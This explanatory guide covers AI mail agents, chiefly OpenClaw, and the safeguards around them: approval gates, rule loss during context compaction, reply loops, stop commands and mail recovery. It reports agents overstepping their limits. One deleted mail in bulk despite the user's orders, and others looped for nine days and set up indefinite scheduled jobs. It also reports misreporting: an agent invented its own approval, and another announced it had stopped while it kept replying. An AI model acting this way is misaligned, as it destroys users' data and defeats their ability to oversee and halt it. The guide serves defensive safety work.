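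| Standing instruction file | Survives if the software reloads the file | No protection | The model misreads the rule or edits the file |
| Approval gate | Still in force | Still in force | The agent uses a route the gate doesn't cover, or the user approves without looking |
| Missing permission | Still in force | Still in force | The agent finds another credential |

Users can make an instruction in a chat message somewhat more likely to survive when the conversation is summarised. In Wang and colleagues' wider tests, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. With one summarising prompt, marking an instruction as an important constraint raised retention from 24% to 38%. Instructions near the end of the conversation survived more often than those at the start, and repeating an instruction improved retention up to about ten repetitions.

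Keeping runs short probably helps more. At 10,000 tokens, summaries kept about 90% of the instructions in one test setting. The 200-message cap in the previous section's sample request also helps, because 200 emails of 400 tokens each total 80,000 tokens, which fit in a 200,000-token window without compaction. Each new batch should start in a new session with the rule restated.

A standing instruction file is a better place for an approval rule than the chat, provided that the software loads the file separately. Chen placed the same rules in different parts of the context. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's instruction and by 45 when it was in a memory entry. It did not raise them when the rule was in the system message, the block of instructions that the software preserves at the top of the context. Chen's memory entries were part of the history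 that the software compacted, so a file that OpenClaw adds afresh should do better, but a user would want to check that OpenClaw does add it again after a compaction.

Developers could keep an approval rule in force automatically. Chen's "constraint pinning" copies rules into a protected buffer and restores them after every compaction. It uses about 47 tokens and reduced violations in the main tests to zero. Wang and colleagues had a small model collect lasting instructions from the user's messages as they arrived. This method preserved over 90% of them.

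### Would the agent's own "hard rule" bind it?

The approval rule that Yue's agent wrote in MEMORY.md will probably outlast the conversation. OpenClaw Playbook, which sells guides to OpenClaw, says these memory files are plain text, meant for lasting facts and decisions.

A rule saved in MEMORY.md still doesn't bind the agent the way a gate would. Wang and colleagues' agent sometimes deleted mail even when the rule was in the latest message, and the agent that made up its own approval could have claimed to be following a rule like Yue's. An agent that can write to MEMORY.md can presumably also shorten or overwrite the rule when it later tidies the file.

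The reminder to save notes before compaction has a similar weakness, because the model decides what is important. It might save the names of 120 newsletter senders and leave out the instruction to wait for approval.

### OpenClaw's command and workflow approvals

OpenClaw had an approval gate before the February accident. In January, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* (2026) described a check on commands that a sandboxed agent tries to run on a real machine. The software allowed a command only if it passed both the policy and a list of permitted commands and, optionally, the user approved it. Yue's agent trashed mail through "Exec", so a gate on such commands could have held each deletion until she responded. The comment about a "nuclear option" would have been a fairly clear warning if the prompt had displayed it.

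According to an undated edition of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the agent runs commands on the user's machine without approval prompts unless the user turns them on. The document calls this "YOLO mode". It is convenient for renaming photos, but a poor default for a program with access to a mailbox. It's unclear whether Yue's version had the same default.

OpenClaw has three settings for approval prompts. With "off" it never prompts the user, with "on-miss" it prompts when a command isn't on the list of permitted commands, and with "always" it prompts for every command, even those the user has chosen to allow permanently. When prompts are off, a model working on a request from a chat app can't turn them on for one risky command. The model can still ask a question in the chat, but nothing outside the model then stops the command from running.

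Under the "on-miss" setting, if the permitted list contains a whole mail program, the agent can use it to search and trash messages without a prompt. It is safer to permit only a small search script, stored where the agent can't edit it, and leave the mail program off the list. OpenClaw's strict mode closes a related gap by requiring approval for code typed directly into a command, as with `python -c`.

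An approval prompt may also arrive when nobody can answer it. If the software can't reach a screen to show the prompt, it blocks the command by default, but users can set it to run the command instead. Anyone who turns on prompts for a mailbox should check that this fallback is still "deny", particularly if the agent works at night.

Command approvals cover only commands, so they may miss a deletion that the agent makes through a browser or a separate mail connector. According to CoClaw, the documentation for OpenClaw's workflow tool, Lobster, describes action plans that wait for the user's approval before any tools run. Such a plan suits an inbox cleanup better, since the user can judge it as a whole instead of approving fifty separate commands. There is no evidence that Yue was using Lobster.

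### What Claude Duet and Vibe do by default

The commercial assistants ask for approval on more actions by default. As of October 2026, Claude Duet asks before it sends a message or deletes a file, though it may not ask before it trashes or archives an email.

Mistral's rule for Vibe is a good standard for sending, because the user approves the message that will go out rather than the agent's description of it. The rule doesn't cover moving mail to the trash, which Vibe's Gmail access also allows. Before asking either assistant to tidy an inbox, a user could have it trash one worthless message and see whether it asks for approval first.

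These defaults are gates only if ordinary software enforces them. If a company has only instructed its model to ask first, the default is a standing instruction with the weaknesses described above, and people outside the company can't tell it from a gate until one fails.

### Approval fatigue

Requiring approval for every action takes up the user's time and can make bad requests easy to miss. Suppose an agent archives 200 messages one at a time and the user spends five seconds on each prompt. That takes about 17 minutes, and if the agent is wrong about 2% of the messages, the user has to notice four bad requests among 196 good ones. Someone who has just tapped "approve" a hundred times in a row may well miss them.

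There is little evidence of this kind of fatigue among people who use mail agents. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), which draws on what people have written about OpenClaw and similar agents, includes a complaint from someone who opened the Claude app expecting finished work and found that everything had been held up by a request to approve something already on the allowed list. One of Zhou and colleagues' participants had a similar complaint about checking every step. These complaints suggest that needless prompts annoy people and may lead them to turn off the approval requirement, but they don't show how often people approve a harmful action without reading it.

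It makes sense for the agent to ask for approval less often and show the user more each time. For the 200 messages, it could present one list grouped by sender, as in the sample request. The software could then archive those messages and leave any others in the inbox until the user approves them too.

Risk tiers reduce the number of prompts further. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) recommends manual confirmation before high-risk operations, and cancelling at once if the proposed action differs from the request. For a mailbox and calendar, the tiers might be:

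| Action | Approval |
|---|---|
| Search, count, read, write a draft | None |
| Archive or label | One per batch |
| Move to trash | One per group of senders, with a count and sample subjects |
| Send an email, invite guests or move their meeting | Each time, showing the recipients and the full text |
| Delete permanently, empty the trash or create a filter | Withhold the permission |

The tiers depend partly on the user. Someone who treats the inbox as a to-do list might want to approve archiving by sender too. A shop owner who sends the same opening hours twenty times a day might reasonably let the agent send that one message without asking, as long as the software locks the wording and limits how many go out.

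## Keeping automatic replies from looping

A shop that lets its agent send out opening hours without approval will eventually get an enquiry from another program. If that program also answers everything it receives, the two can keep replying to each other until somebody notices. Mail administrators dealt with such loops long before language models, and some of their remedies also work for agents.

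### Two out-of-office replies

A mail loop occurs when two or more automatic senders answer each other without end. Suppose Anna emails Ben, who is away, and then leaves on a two-week holiday with her own out-of-office reply switched on. Ben's mail program replies that he is away, Anna's program replies to that message, and Ben's replies again. If each reply takes five seconds, the two programs together send 12 messages a minute, or 17,280 a day. By the time Anna returns, each of them has about 121,000 messages from the other.

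This loop runs at a steady rate because each message produces only one reply. If each message produces several, the number of messages grows every round, a fault that Moore (2004), in *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, calls "sorcerer's apprentice mode". If every message produces two replies, one email becomes more than a million after twenty rounds.

### Reply-all storms

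People can cause a similar flood by pressing "reply all". Each reply goes to everyone on the list, so twenty replies produce 1,000 messages on a list of 50 people and 260,000 on a list of 13,000.

According to *I Survived Bedlam3* (Bliss, 2013), a Microsoft employee looked up their own entry in the company's mail system on 14 October 1997 and found that they were on an unexplained mailing list called "Bedlam DL3". The employee wrote to the whole list asking to be removed. Many recipients replied to everyone with "Me too!", and others told everyone to stop using reply-all.

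In Microsoft's *Me Too!* (2004), Larry Osterman estimates the load without a count of the replies. He assumes that 1,000 of about 13,000 members replied, which makes 13 million messages, and that a fifth of those who replied had asked for receipts, which adds 2.6 million. These messages all went through the system in about an hour. Elsewhere in the post he puts the list at 25,000 people, so the total is only a rough estimate.

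Microsoft's servers also attached a hidden list of recipients to each message, which made the messages larger than they looked. Osterman puts the total traffic at 195 gigabytes. Because of a bug, the program that passed mail between servers crashed on any message with more than 8,000 recipients, but only after delivering it to the first 8,000. When it restarted, it delivered the message to the same people again. Recovery took about two days, and Microsoft then added a per-message recipient limit to its mail server.

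The English health service had a much larger email storm on 14 November 2016. An IT consultant in Croydon emailed a group that she thought had fewer than 20 people, but a software error sent the message to about 840,000 accounts. The official review counted 500 million emails in 75 minutes, compared with three to five million on a normal day, according to Digital Health News' *500m emails flood NHS during #replyallgate* (2017).

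About 595 messages to 840,000 accounts would make 500 million emails, which fits Silicon UK's report that hundreds of people replied. Estimates from the day itself were lower. Digital Health News' *Whoops, I sent an email to 840,000 NHS accounts* (2016) mentions staff who had received as many as 300 replies, which would make roughly 250 million emails across all accounts. The review had better data, and staff may have seen fewer replies because mail was delayed.

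Neither the consultant nor the people who replied could see how long the list was, and the review blamed none of them. An agent's approval prompt would not have helped if it showed only the list's name. The mail system's contract required a limit on how many emails a user could send at once, but the contractor, Accenture, had not yet delivered it. Administrators ended the storm by disabling reply-all and deleting the list.

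Microsoft later automated this kind of response. From 2020, its online mail service would block further replies to a thread for four hours after ten reply-alls to more than 5,000 recipients within an hour. On a list of 840,000, ten replies would still produce 8.4 million emails, about two ordinary days' traffic for the health service, but far fewer than 500 million. According to Microsoft, administrators can now lower the threshold to 1,000 recipients, which is still too high for a storm in a company of 200 people to trigger the block.

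### Rules that deleted or forwarded the wrong mail

A mail rule can do damage without sending a reply. In March 2014 a Florida court emailed an order on legal fees to the law firm Odom & Barlow. LMICK's *Failure to Risk Manage Spam Email Costs Firm Opportunity to Appeal* quotes testimony that the court's log shows the emails went out at 7:28 p.m. on 20 March. The firm said it never received them.

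The firm had set its mail system to delete suspected spam permanently and without notice. ABA Journal's *Law firm's automatic deletion of spam emails is blamed for failure* reports that the firm's IT consultant had advised against this and suggested an outside spam filter, which the firm rejected because of the cost. By the time the other side's lawyers asked about the money, the 30-day deadline for an appeal had passed.

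The firm asked for a new chance to appeal, but the lower court refused, and so did the Florida District Court of Appeal in *Emerald Coast Utilities Authority v. Bear Marcus Pointe, LLC* (2017). According to The Law for Lawyers Today, the appeal court considered that the order had reached the firm, as if someone had put a paper copy in its mailbox. The experts testified only that the filter could have deleted the order, so this cause is probable but not proven. If the filter had moved suspected spam to a folder, someone could have checked there.

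Techdirt's *Border Patrol Agent Forwarded All Emails To Someone Else's Gmail* describes a US border agency employee who meant to forward all his work email to his own Gmail account, but whose forwarding rule sent it to a stranger with a similar name. Nobody noticed until the stranger replied to one of the emails and the reply reached a wider list of Homeland Security staff.

Both rules went on repeating one bad decision with nobody watching, and so could a filter that an agent has created.

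### What the standards ask of automatic replies

Moore's document, the internet standard RFC 3834, forbids automatic responders to answer every message blindly and recommends that they label their replies. The label is the line "Auto-Submitted: auto-replied" in the email's header, the technical information that mail programs usually hide. A responder should not answer any message in which this line has a value other than "no". If Anna's program follows this rule, it ignores Ben's out-of-office reply, and the exchange ends after two messages.

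A second protection uses the return path, which is separate from the "From" line and is the address where mail servers send failure notices. Moore lets a responder leave the return path empty on its own replies and forbids it to answer any message with an empty return path. Automatic replies should go to the return path rather than the "Reply-To" address, because a person may have set "Reply-To" to a whole mailing list. Each reply should also have only one recipient.

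Moore's limit on frequency stops loops even when the labels are missing and only one of the two programs follows it. A program should send an out-of-office notice to the same person only once in several days, with seven as the default. For example, Anna emails Ben, Ben's program sends its notice, and Anna's program sends hers. Ben's program has already sent Anna a notice that week, so the loop ends after three messages. If only Anna's program has the limit, the loop ends after four.

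*Sieve Email Filtering* (Showalter and Freed, 2008), published as the standard RFC 5230, wrote the limit into Sieve, a language for mail-filtering rules. The software records whom it has answered and with which reply, and a different text counts as a new reply. If a user has one notice for mail about a software bug and another for everything else, a colleague who writes once about the bug and once about dinner gets both notices. To make the two count as one, the user gives them the same name, called a handle.

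Mail servers also count hops. Each server that passes on a message adds a line to the message's header, and a server can reject a message that has too many of these lines. This stops two accounts from endlessly forwarding the same message to each other, but it doesn't stop Anna's and Ben's programs from replying to each other, because every reply is a new message and its count starts again.

### Where agents escape these protections

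An agent that sends mail through its user's normal account may leave out the Auto-Submitted line, which makes its replies look as if a person typed them. The user can have the sending script add the line to every reply that goes out without approval. A reply that the user has read and sent doesn't need it.

The receiving system also has to check for the label. If a mail tool passes on only the sender, subject and body, the language model never receives the label and may reply to an out-of-office notice. Ordinary software should therefore drop labelled messages before they reach the model. It can also drop messages with an empty return path and most mailing-list traffic. These checks take little computation and can be reused for agents almost unchanged.

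Sieve's check for repeated replies works less well for agents. An agent writes a fresh text each time, so "Tuesday works for me" and "Great, see you on Tuesday" would count as different replies, and the agent would send both. Treating everything the agent sends without approval as if it had the same handle would fix this, because the check would then depend only on who has received something and when.

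Chat apps have no header to check. Moore explicitly left instant messaging and SMS out of the standard, so each app either marks bots in its own way or doesn't mark them at all.

Providers' sending limits are too high to help. Microsoft's *Exchange Online to introduce External Recipient Rate Limit* (2024) gives an existing limit of 10,000 recipients a day and a planned limit of 2,000 outside the organisation. Even under the planned limit, an agent could repeat Boyd's 500 messages by email four times in a day. As of June 2025, Microsoft had postponed that limit for existing customers to October 2026.

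### The nine-day conversation between Ash and Flux

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran OpenClaw agents with Discord and email accounts while twenty researchers tried to make them fail. At one point, a person kept an exchange between two or more agents going by stepping in every few messages. The exchange seemed endless, and the agents' owner panicked and took one of them, Flux, offline.

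The researchers then tried to produce a real loop. One of them told Flux and another agent, Ash, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. In that time the agents designed a coordination protocol, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

The researcher had told the agents to keep asking questions, so this is weak evidence that agents would start an open-ended exchange, but good evidence that they may not end one by themselves. In another attempt, the same two agents were only supposed to compare notes on their projects. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code for comparison. It realized its mistake and ended the exchange after about six minutes.

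Telling an agent to stop replying once a conversation is over doesn't reliably work either. During an argument in the same study, Ash announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times but kept replying whenever someone new addressed it. Shapira and colleagues note that Ash had no way to mute the conversation. Its announcement was only a chat message and didn't stop the software from delivering new ones.

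### OpenClaw's guard against bots answering bots

OpenClaw's *Bot loop protection* describes a check that runs outside the model. If two bots send each other more than 20 messages in total within 60 seconds, OpenClaw suppresses the exchange for the next 60 seconds.

In July 2026 OpenClaw claimed that this guard prevents two bots from replying to each other indefinitely. The developers have since changed the wording and now acknowledge that slower exchanges can continue. For example, two bots that together post a message every three seconds stay within the limit and can produce 28,800 messages a day. The guard probably wouldn't have stopped Ash and Flux either. Their 60,000 tokens over nine days amount to fewer than 30 messages an hour, even if the messages averaged only ten tokens.

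The guard covers Discord, Feishu, Google Chat, Matrix, Mattermost, Slack and Telegram, where OpenClaw can identify bots. It doesn't cover email, WhatsApp or iMessage. On iMessage, OpenClaw keeps a record of the messages it has handled so that a restart doesn't make the agent answer them twice, and it doesn't treat a thumbs-up as a message that needs a reply. By default, new senders also need the owner's approval. But if both members of a couple connect agents to their iMessage accounts and approve each other, every reply is a new message from an approved sender, so none of these checks stops the agents from replying to each other.

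OpenClaw has a stricter limit for when several of its own agents answer the same message in a group. They get at most four rounds and 32 turns in total, so even a slow exchange ends.

Users can also choose which bots their agent answers. *Discord 安全配置指南*, a Chinese-language setup guide from one OpenClaw user project, warns of bots that copied each other's answers, then began to mention each other and made a channel unusable. It recommends that a bot answer another bot only when that bot mentions it by name. This fails if the bots mention each other in their replies, as those in the guide's own example began to do. The guide is weak evidence of how often such loops happen. Ignoring all other bots is safer for a personal assistant, which rarely needs to talk to them.

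### Sending limits for a personal agent

These limits apply to messages that an agent sends without approval. The numbers are starting points for one person's account.

| Limit | Starting value | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | One per thread, and one per person per day | One wrong reply to each person |
| Daily cap | 10 messages, then none until the user has looked at them | Up to 10 wrong messages |
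| Recipients | Named people on a list, one per message | A wrong message to someone on the list |

If an agent replies only once per thread, an exchange with another agent ends after at most four messages, including the one that opened the thread, even if the other agent answers every message. As with Anna's and Ben's programs, only one side needs the limit. The limit per person is needed because some software starts a new thread with every message.

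The daily cap catches whatever the other limits miss, including messages that aren't replies. It would have stopped the flood from Boyd's agent after 10 messages. The cap should not reset automatically at midnight, because a slow loop like Ash and Flux's would then send another 10 messages every day and reach 90 by the ninth day.

A list of permitted recipients would probably have spared Boyd's random contacts, but not his wife, who would presumably have been on it. The list should contain only individuals, not group addresses, since one group address can reach 840,000 accounts. The agent also shouldn't use reply-all.

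The software that sends the messages has to enforce these limits. A small sending script can count messages and block any over the limit, as long as the agent can't edit the script, reset the count or find another way to send. If OpenClaw's guard covers the chat app, a user could try setting it to 10 messages in 86,400 seconds, which would make it a daily cap for each pair of bots. The user could then check that the cap holds with two test bots.

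A limit of one automatic reply per thread makes an agent worse at arranging meetings, which can easily take four or five emails. The user can approve the later replies individually or raise the limit for that thread. A shop owner who is asked about opening hours twenty times a day needs a higher daily cap on total replies, perhaps 30, but can keep the limit of one reply per customer per day, because a second reply would only repeat the first.

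## Stopping an agent that is already running

A daily cap works even if nobody is watching. A user who sees mail disappearing will want to stop the agent at once, usually from the phone they used to start it. But a stop message sent in a chat app has no effect until the gateway recognises it as a command, and it can fail at several points before then.

### Delivery and the sender check

The chat app's connection to the gateway can break without stopping the agent, because the agent's commands reach the mail provider by a separate route. The agent can therefore keep deleting mail while the user's messages to it go undelivered.

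The gateway then checks who sent the message. In February, OpenClaw ignored `/stop` from people the owner hadn't authorised but obeyed a plain "stop" from them. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25114* (2026) lists versions up to 2026.2.26 as affected. OpenClaw's code change *fix(security): enforce auth for abort triggers and models* extended the check to plain words and shipped in version 2026.3.1. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-8m9v-xpgf-g99m* (2026) rates the flaw as medium severity.

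The check makes sense, since a stranger in a shared channel shouldn't be able to halt someone else's work. But if an agent floods someone with messages, as Boyd's did to his wife, that person can't stop it by replying "stop" unless the owner has authorised them. The owner can have the same problem when writing from a second phone number. According to the how-to site All Things How, the gateway drops commands from senders who aren't on its list, so a user whose `/stop` has no effect should check that their own ID is there.

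### The six words

If the sender passes the check, the software compares the message with its abort triggers, the words and phrases it treats as an order to end the current run. The comparison happens outside the model, so a trigger works even while the model is busy.

OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* contains the list of words that stop the agent, before and after February's revision. Before the revision, only the command `/stop` and six words worked: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. The software removed any spaces around the message, put it in lower case and looked for an exact match, so "STOP" worked but "stop!" and "stop now" didn't. An older test required the program to reject "stop please".

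None of the messages Yue sent during the deletion matched any of the six words. "STOP OPENCLAW" begins with one of them, but the whole message had to match.

Version 2026.2.24 accepts all three of her orders: "do not do that", "stop don't do anything" and "stop openclaw". According to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), pull request 25103 added these phrases, and the program now accepts punctuation, as in "STOP OPENCLAW!!!". The release also added stop words in other languages, including Spanish, Chinese and Arabic. It is dated 25 February in OpenClaw's update feed, two or three days after Yue's post. The notes don't mention Yue, but three phrases in her exact words are unlikely to be a coincidence.

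Yue's orders probably failed because the software didn't recognise them as orders to stop. She hasn't published her software version or settings, so this is an inference. A broken connection is less likely, since the agent's commands kept appearing in her chat and messages were therefore getting through in at least that direction. The code also supports the advice she received on X that "stop" by itself would have worked. With the new list, "Do not do that" should have ended the run two minutes before her last message.

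### What happens to every other message

A message that isn't an abort trigger or another command is ordinary input for the model. If a run is already under way, the queue mode determines when the model receives it.

| Queue mode | What the software does with "leave those alone" |
|---|---|
| collect | Holds it until the run ends, then gives it to the model together with other waiting messages |
| followup | Holds it until the run ends, then gives the waiting messages to the model one at a time |
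| steer | Gives it to the model during the run, after the current tool call or batch of calls |
| interrupt | Aborts the run, then starts a new one with the newest message |

OpenClaw's default queue mode in February 2026 was probably "collect", under which the model would have received none of Yue's messages until it had finished. OpenClaw's *Command Queue* (2026) gives "collect" as the default in January, and a third-party guide, OpenClaw Optimization's *streaming and queue mode*, still gives it in March. By May, OpenClaw's *Command queue* gave "steer". A delay in receiving the messages would explain why the agent carried on, so there is no need to assume that the model read her orders and ignored them.

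Sending more messages doesn't help stop the agent in "collect" mode. In January the queue held 20 messages per session by default. When more arrived, the software dropped some and kept a short summary of them for the next run, so a user's first order to stop might have reached the model only in summary form.

Steering is faster, but how much it prevents depends on the version. In January, OpenClaw finished the current tool call and cancelled the rest. In July, OpenClaw's *Steering queue* said the software completed every call in the current batch before the model received the new message. According to a newer edition, the software can skip calls it hasn't started if they run one after another, but none if they run in parallel. If the model has requested ten parallel deletions, it receives the user's message after all ten have run.

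None of these versions lets an ordinary steered message interrupt a call that is already running. Even when the model receives the message, it has to read it correctly and change what it is doing. The newer edition warns that an ordinary request to stop, whether queued or steered, doesn't confirm that the work has stopped. Steering suits a correction such as "leave my sister's emails alone", but it's a poor way to stop an agent in an emergency.

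The "interrupt" mode is the safest of the four for a large cleanup because any authorised message aborts the run, even "What's going on?" The user can switch it on for one conversation with `/queue interrupt`. However, "thanks, looking good" also aborts the run. The software then starts a new run with that message. The unfinished job is still in the model's context, so the model may respond to "looking good" by resuming it.

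### What a matched stop can leave running

An agent that trashes 50 messages per call and makes one call every 2 seconds would trash 1,500 messages a minute, or 4,500 in the three minutes between Yue's first message and her last. The rate is hypothetical, and Yue's agent may well have been slower, since it reported hundreds of messages in all.

In OpenClaw, `/stop` aborts the current run and clears the messages waiting in that session. A separate OpenClaw change, *fix: /stop aborts subagents*, made it also stop any sub-agents, which are helper agents that the run has started. According to a July edition of OpenClaw's *Command queue*, the software cancels waiting messages before it aborts the run. Otherwise, the end of the run could release the next message and start the agent again.

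Stopping the agent doesn't withdraw a request that the mail provider has already accepted. If the agent has just asked Gmail to trash 50 messages, Gmail can still trash them. At the hypothetical rate, the user loses at most 50 messages per call in progress, which is the smallest of these losses.

The agent can write a shell loop, a single command that searches for old mail, trashes what it finds and repeats until nothing is left. The model requests this command once, and the computer then repeats the deletions without further input from the model. The screenshot that Willison describes includes a comment about repeating the process, which may refer to such a loop or only to the model's plan to send more commands. If there was a loop, Yue's messages could have stopped the deletions only if the model had read them and ended the running command.

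By default, OpenClaw moves a command to the background if it takes more than 10 seconds, according to *Background Exec and Process Tool* (March 2026). The software then returns control to the model and kills the command only after 30 minutes. *Background Exec + Process Tool* (January 2026) gives the same defaults, so they probably applied in February as well. At the invented rate of 1,500 messages a minute, a loop that ran for the full 30 minutes would trash 45,000 messages, more than many people have.

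Stopping the run may not stop such a process. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* gives a separate procedure, in which the user asks the agent to kill the process by its session number. The user therefore has to know that the process exists and send another request to the model that has just misbehaved. The chat command `!stop` kills background shell processes directly, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-35667* (2026), but a user in a hurry could easily confuse it with `/stop`.

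Killing a command can also leave programs it started still running. In another open-source agent, timed-out commands kept running in the background because the software ended only the parent shell. In February, a contributor, lunareed720 (2026), proposed a fix that ends the whole group of processes.

OpenClaw can run scheduled jobs in their own sessions, and `/stop` acts on the session in which the user sends it. If a nightly cleanup is running in a separate session, sending "stop" in the Telegram chat probably won't stop it. Stopping one run also doesn't cancel later runs, so the user has to delete or disable the job.

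The abort can also be slow. Resetting a session in OpenClaw is meant to end its active run first, but the reset can return an error if the run doesn't stop in time (OpenClaw, 2026, notes for version 2026.2.14). A user should therefore wait for the software's confirmation and then check that the number of messages in the inbox has stopped falling. The model's own statement that it has stopped is weaker evidence. Ash, for example, repeatedly announced that it was done responding and then responded again.

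### Five ways to stop, ranked

The table ranks the methods by how quickly a user with only a phone could use them. The times are rough estimates.

| Method | Speed | Reach | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort command | Seconds | The run in that chat, its queue and its sub-agents | Background processes and jobs in other sessions |
| Control panel | Seconds if already open | The run in the selected session | The same as the abort command |
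| Revoking the token | A minute or two | Every program that uses that grant, on any machine | Other credentials, browser sessions, and chat accounts |
| Cutting the network | Seconds at the machine, longer from elsewhere | Everything on that machine that needs the internet | Agents in the cloud, and work that resumes on reconnection |
| Killing the process | Under a minute at the machine, longer from elsewhere | Every session on that gateway | Detached processes, and work that resumes after a restart |

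The user should try the abort command first because it takes almost no time. The message should contain only `/stop` or "stop". If the software doesn't confirm within a few seconds, it's better to move on to the next method than to try other wordings.

OpenClaw's control panel, a page in the browser, has a Stop button, so the user doesn't have to find the right words to stop the agent. The panel also has a "Send now" link, which interrupts some running tools and gives the model a waiting message. Because the run continues after "Send now", Stop is the right button in an emergency. The panel is of little use on a phone unless the user has already set up access from outside the home.

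Revoking the token in the mail provider's settings is the best second step for someone away from the machine, because it doesn't depend on the chat app, the gateway or the model. It also stops a background loop, whose next request will fail. If Yue's agent used an OAuth grant, she could probably have stopped the deletions this way from her phone, even after her chat messages failed. Finding the right page under stress might have taken a minute, in which the agent would have deleted 1,500 messages at the invented rate, and running to a computer in the next room could well have been faster. The provider may also take some time to apply the revocation.

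For a user at the machine, the quickest way to cut the agent off from the mailbox is to switch off Wi-Fi and unplug any network cable. This blocks the gateway, its loops and any leftover child processes without the user having to identify them first. The user can then look for those processes without losing more mail. If the user reconnects before killing them, a loop that retries failed requests will carry on where it left off.

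*OpenClaw Background Service Won't Stop* (Ivy Chen, 2026), published on a software vendor's site, explains that closing OpenClaw's window isn't enough to stop the gateway, because it runs as a background service. The proper command is `openclaw gateway stop`, which All Things How notes that people confuse with `/stop`. If the user kills the gateway some other way, the operating system may restart it. Yue said that she killed all the processes on the host, which was cruder but more likely to catch a loop that had separated from the gateway.

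Restarting the gateway can resume some of the actions that the user wanted to stop. According to OpenClaw Hub's *OpenClaw Releases* (2026), version 2026.2.13 introduced a queue that saves outgoing messages and retries undelivered ones after a crash. This helps after a power failure, but if someone kills the gateway to stop a flood of messages, the last few could still go out when it restarts. The gateway can also run scheduled jobs that it missed while it was off. Since version 2026.2.14, it skips any job that the shutdown interrupted, which prevents a runaway job from restarting by itself.

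None of the five methods removes a filter that the agent has created, so the user has to delete it in the mail settings.

### Stop controls in commercial assistants

A user can't kill the process of an assistant that runs on a company's servers, such as Claude Duet, or stop it by switching off their home Wi-Fi. They depend on the company's stop control and on revoking the assistant's access. This isn't necessarily worse than running the assistant at home, because the company can build a stop button that works from a phone, so the user doesn't have to get to a particular computer. But Duet can check its user's accounts every few hours, so the user would want to know whether the button also cancels the next check or only ends the current task.

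Coding agents are a useful comparison because people often send them corrections in the middle of a job. According to Replit's *Steer or queue follow-up messages*, a message to Replit's agent joins the current work by default, but it can instead wait until that work is finished. GitHub's toolkit for building agents has a similar option. GitHub's *steering and queueing* says that the software adds an "immediate" message before the next request to the model. The message therefore does not immediately affect a command that is already running.

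A stop button may not end everything an agent has started. Zoo Code's developers report that the coding agent's Stop button ends background jobs in only one of its two types of terminal. In *Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes*, a user of Google's Antigravity describes pressing Stop Task with no visible effect and having to force-quit the leftover processes. This is one person's complaint about tasks that seemed to have already finished their work, so it doesn't show that the button generally fails. It does show why a changed icon on the screen is poor evidence that a process has ended.

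Closing an app may only postpone a scheduled task. According to Anthropic's description of Cowork, its general-purpose desktop agent, which Willison quoted in February 2026, Cowork skips a task if the computer is asleep or the app is closed at the scheduled time. It then runs the task when the computer wakes or the user reopens the app. Someone who closes Cowork to prevent a bad inbox cleanup at six o'clock could therefore start it by opening the app the next morning.

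### Exact phrases or the model's judgement

Checking the user's messages against a list of exact stop phrases is fast and predictable. It works without a connection to the model provider and doesn't depend on the model to interpret the command correctly or follow it. But the user has to remember the right words while panicking.

OpenClaw's longer list only partly solves this. It doesn't include "stop deleting my emails", a natural thing to type while watching an agent do that. It also omits "wait", which worked in February, and adds "halt". The developers may have removed "wait" because people often type it for other reasons, but a user who learned the old list could still type it and fail to stop the agent.

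Treating any message that contains "stop" as a stop command would catch more emergencies, but it would also catch "don't stop until the inbox is empty" and "stop the shoe shop's newsletters". The developers evidently had trouble deciding which phrases should count. The February code change at first excluded "do not do that", which could be a correction of one detail, but the release included it. In both versions, the phrase had to be the whole message.

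A model could tell these sentences apart fairly well. But the agent's own model may receive the message too late, and it is the same model that made the mistake. A separate small model could read each message as it arrives and signal the software to abort if the user seems to want that. This second model would sometimes be wrong and would need its own connection, so it should add to the exact list rather than replace it.

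Stopping an agent by mistake usually does less harm than missing a real order to stop, so it's better for the software to stop too easily. If it wrongly aborts an inbox cleanup, the user loses perhaps 30 seconds telling the agent to continue. If it misses a real order for 30 seconds, the agent in the invented example trashes another 750 messages. Calendar changes are a partial exception, because an abort halfway through moving a meeting could leave both the old and the new event in place. The user would have to tidy that up, but that's usually better than letting the agent move the remaining meetings.

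Another agent program, GoClaw, lets users choose their own emergency words. According to GoClaw's *Panic Stop*, the default is "STOP" in capitals or lower case, and "stop stop stop" also works. Many people would repeat the word in a panic, so accepting the repetition covers one likely mistake without involving a model. OpenClaw users can get part of the same benefit by saving `/stop` as a keyboard shortcut on their phone, so they don't have to compose a message in an emergency.

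## Recovering deleted and archived mail and calendar events

Once the agent has stopped, it's safer to leave it off than to tell it to put everything back. It's also safer to save the agent's records and check the mailbox for what changed before restoring anything. Gmail keeps trashed messages for 30 days, but the change history that can identify wrongly archived messages may last only a week, so the user should collect it on the first day.

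### Before restoring anything

The first step is to withdraw the agent's permission to change the mailbox, so that a scheduled job or leftover process can't keep changing it during the repair. The next step is to check the logs. OpenClaw's transcript contains the commands that the agent sent, including those from before a compaction, and the output of background commands may list the messages they moved. Copying these files to another computer preserves them if the user later uninstalls OpenClaw.

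Until the repair is complete, the user shouldn't empty the trash or tidy the mailbox by hand. Messages they archive themselves are hard to tell from the ones the agent archived. Someone with a work account should call the administrator at once. Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email* recommends that organisations using Vault, Google's archiving service for companies, place a hold on the user's mail to keep Google from purging it.

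The agent's own summary, such as the "hundreds" that Yue's agent reported, is too vague a basis for the repair.

### What Gmail does with each command

Gmail permanently deletes a message after 30 days in the trash, according to Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages*. Until then, the user can move it out of the trash, or a program can do so with the `untrash` command, which takes one message per request. The command doesn't put the message back in the inbox. OpenWork Labs' *Restore a Gmail message from trash*, a guide to a connector for Google accounts, describes adding the inbox label in a separate step.

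An agent can also trash a whole thread with one command. Google then moves every message in the thread to the trash, including any the user archived years ago.

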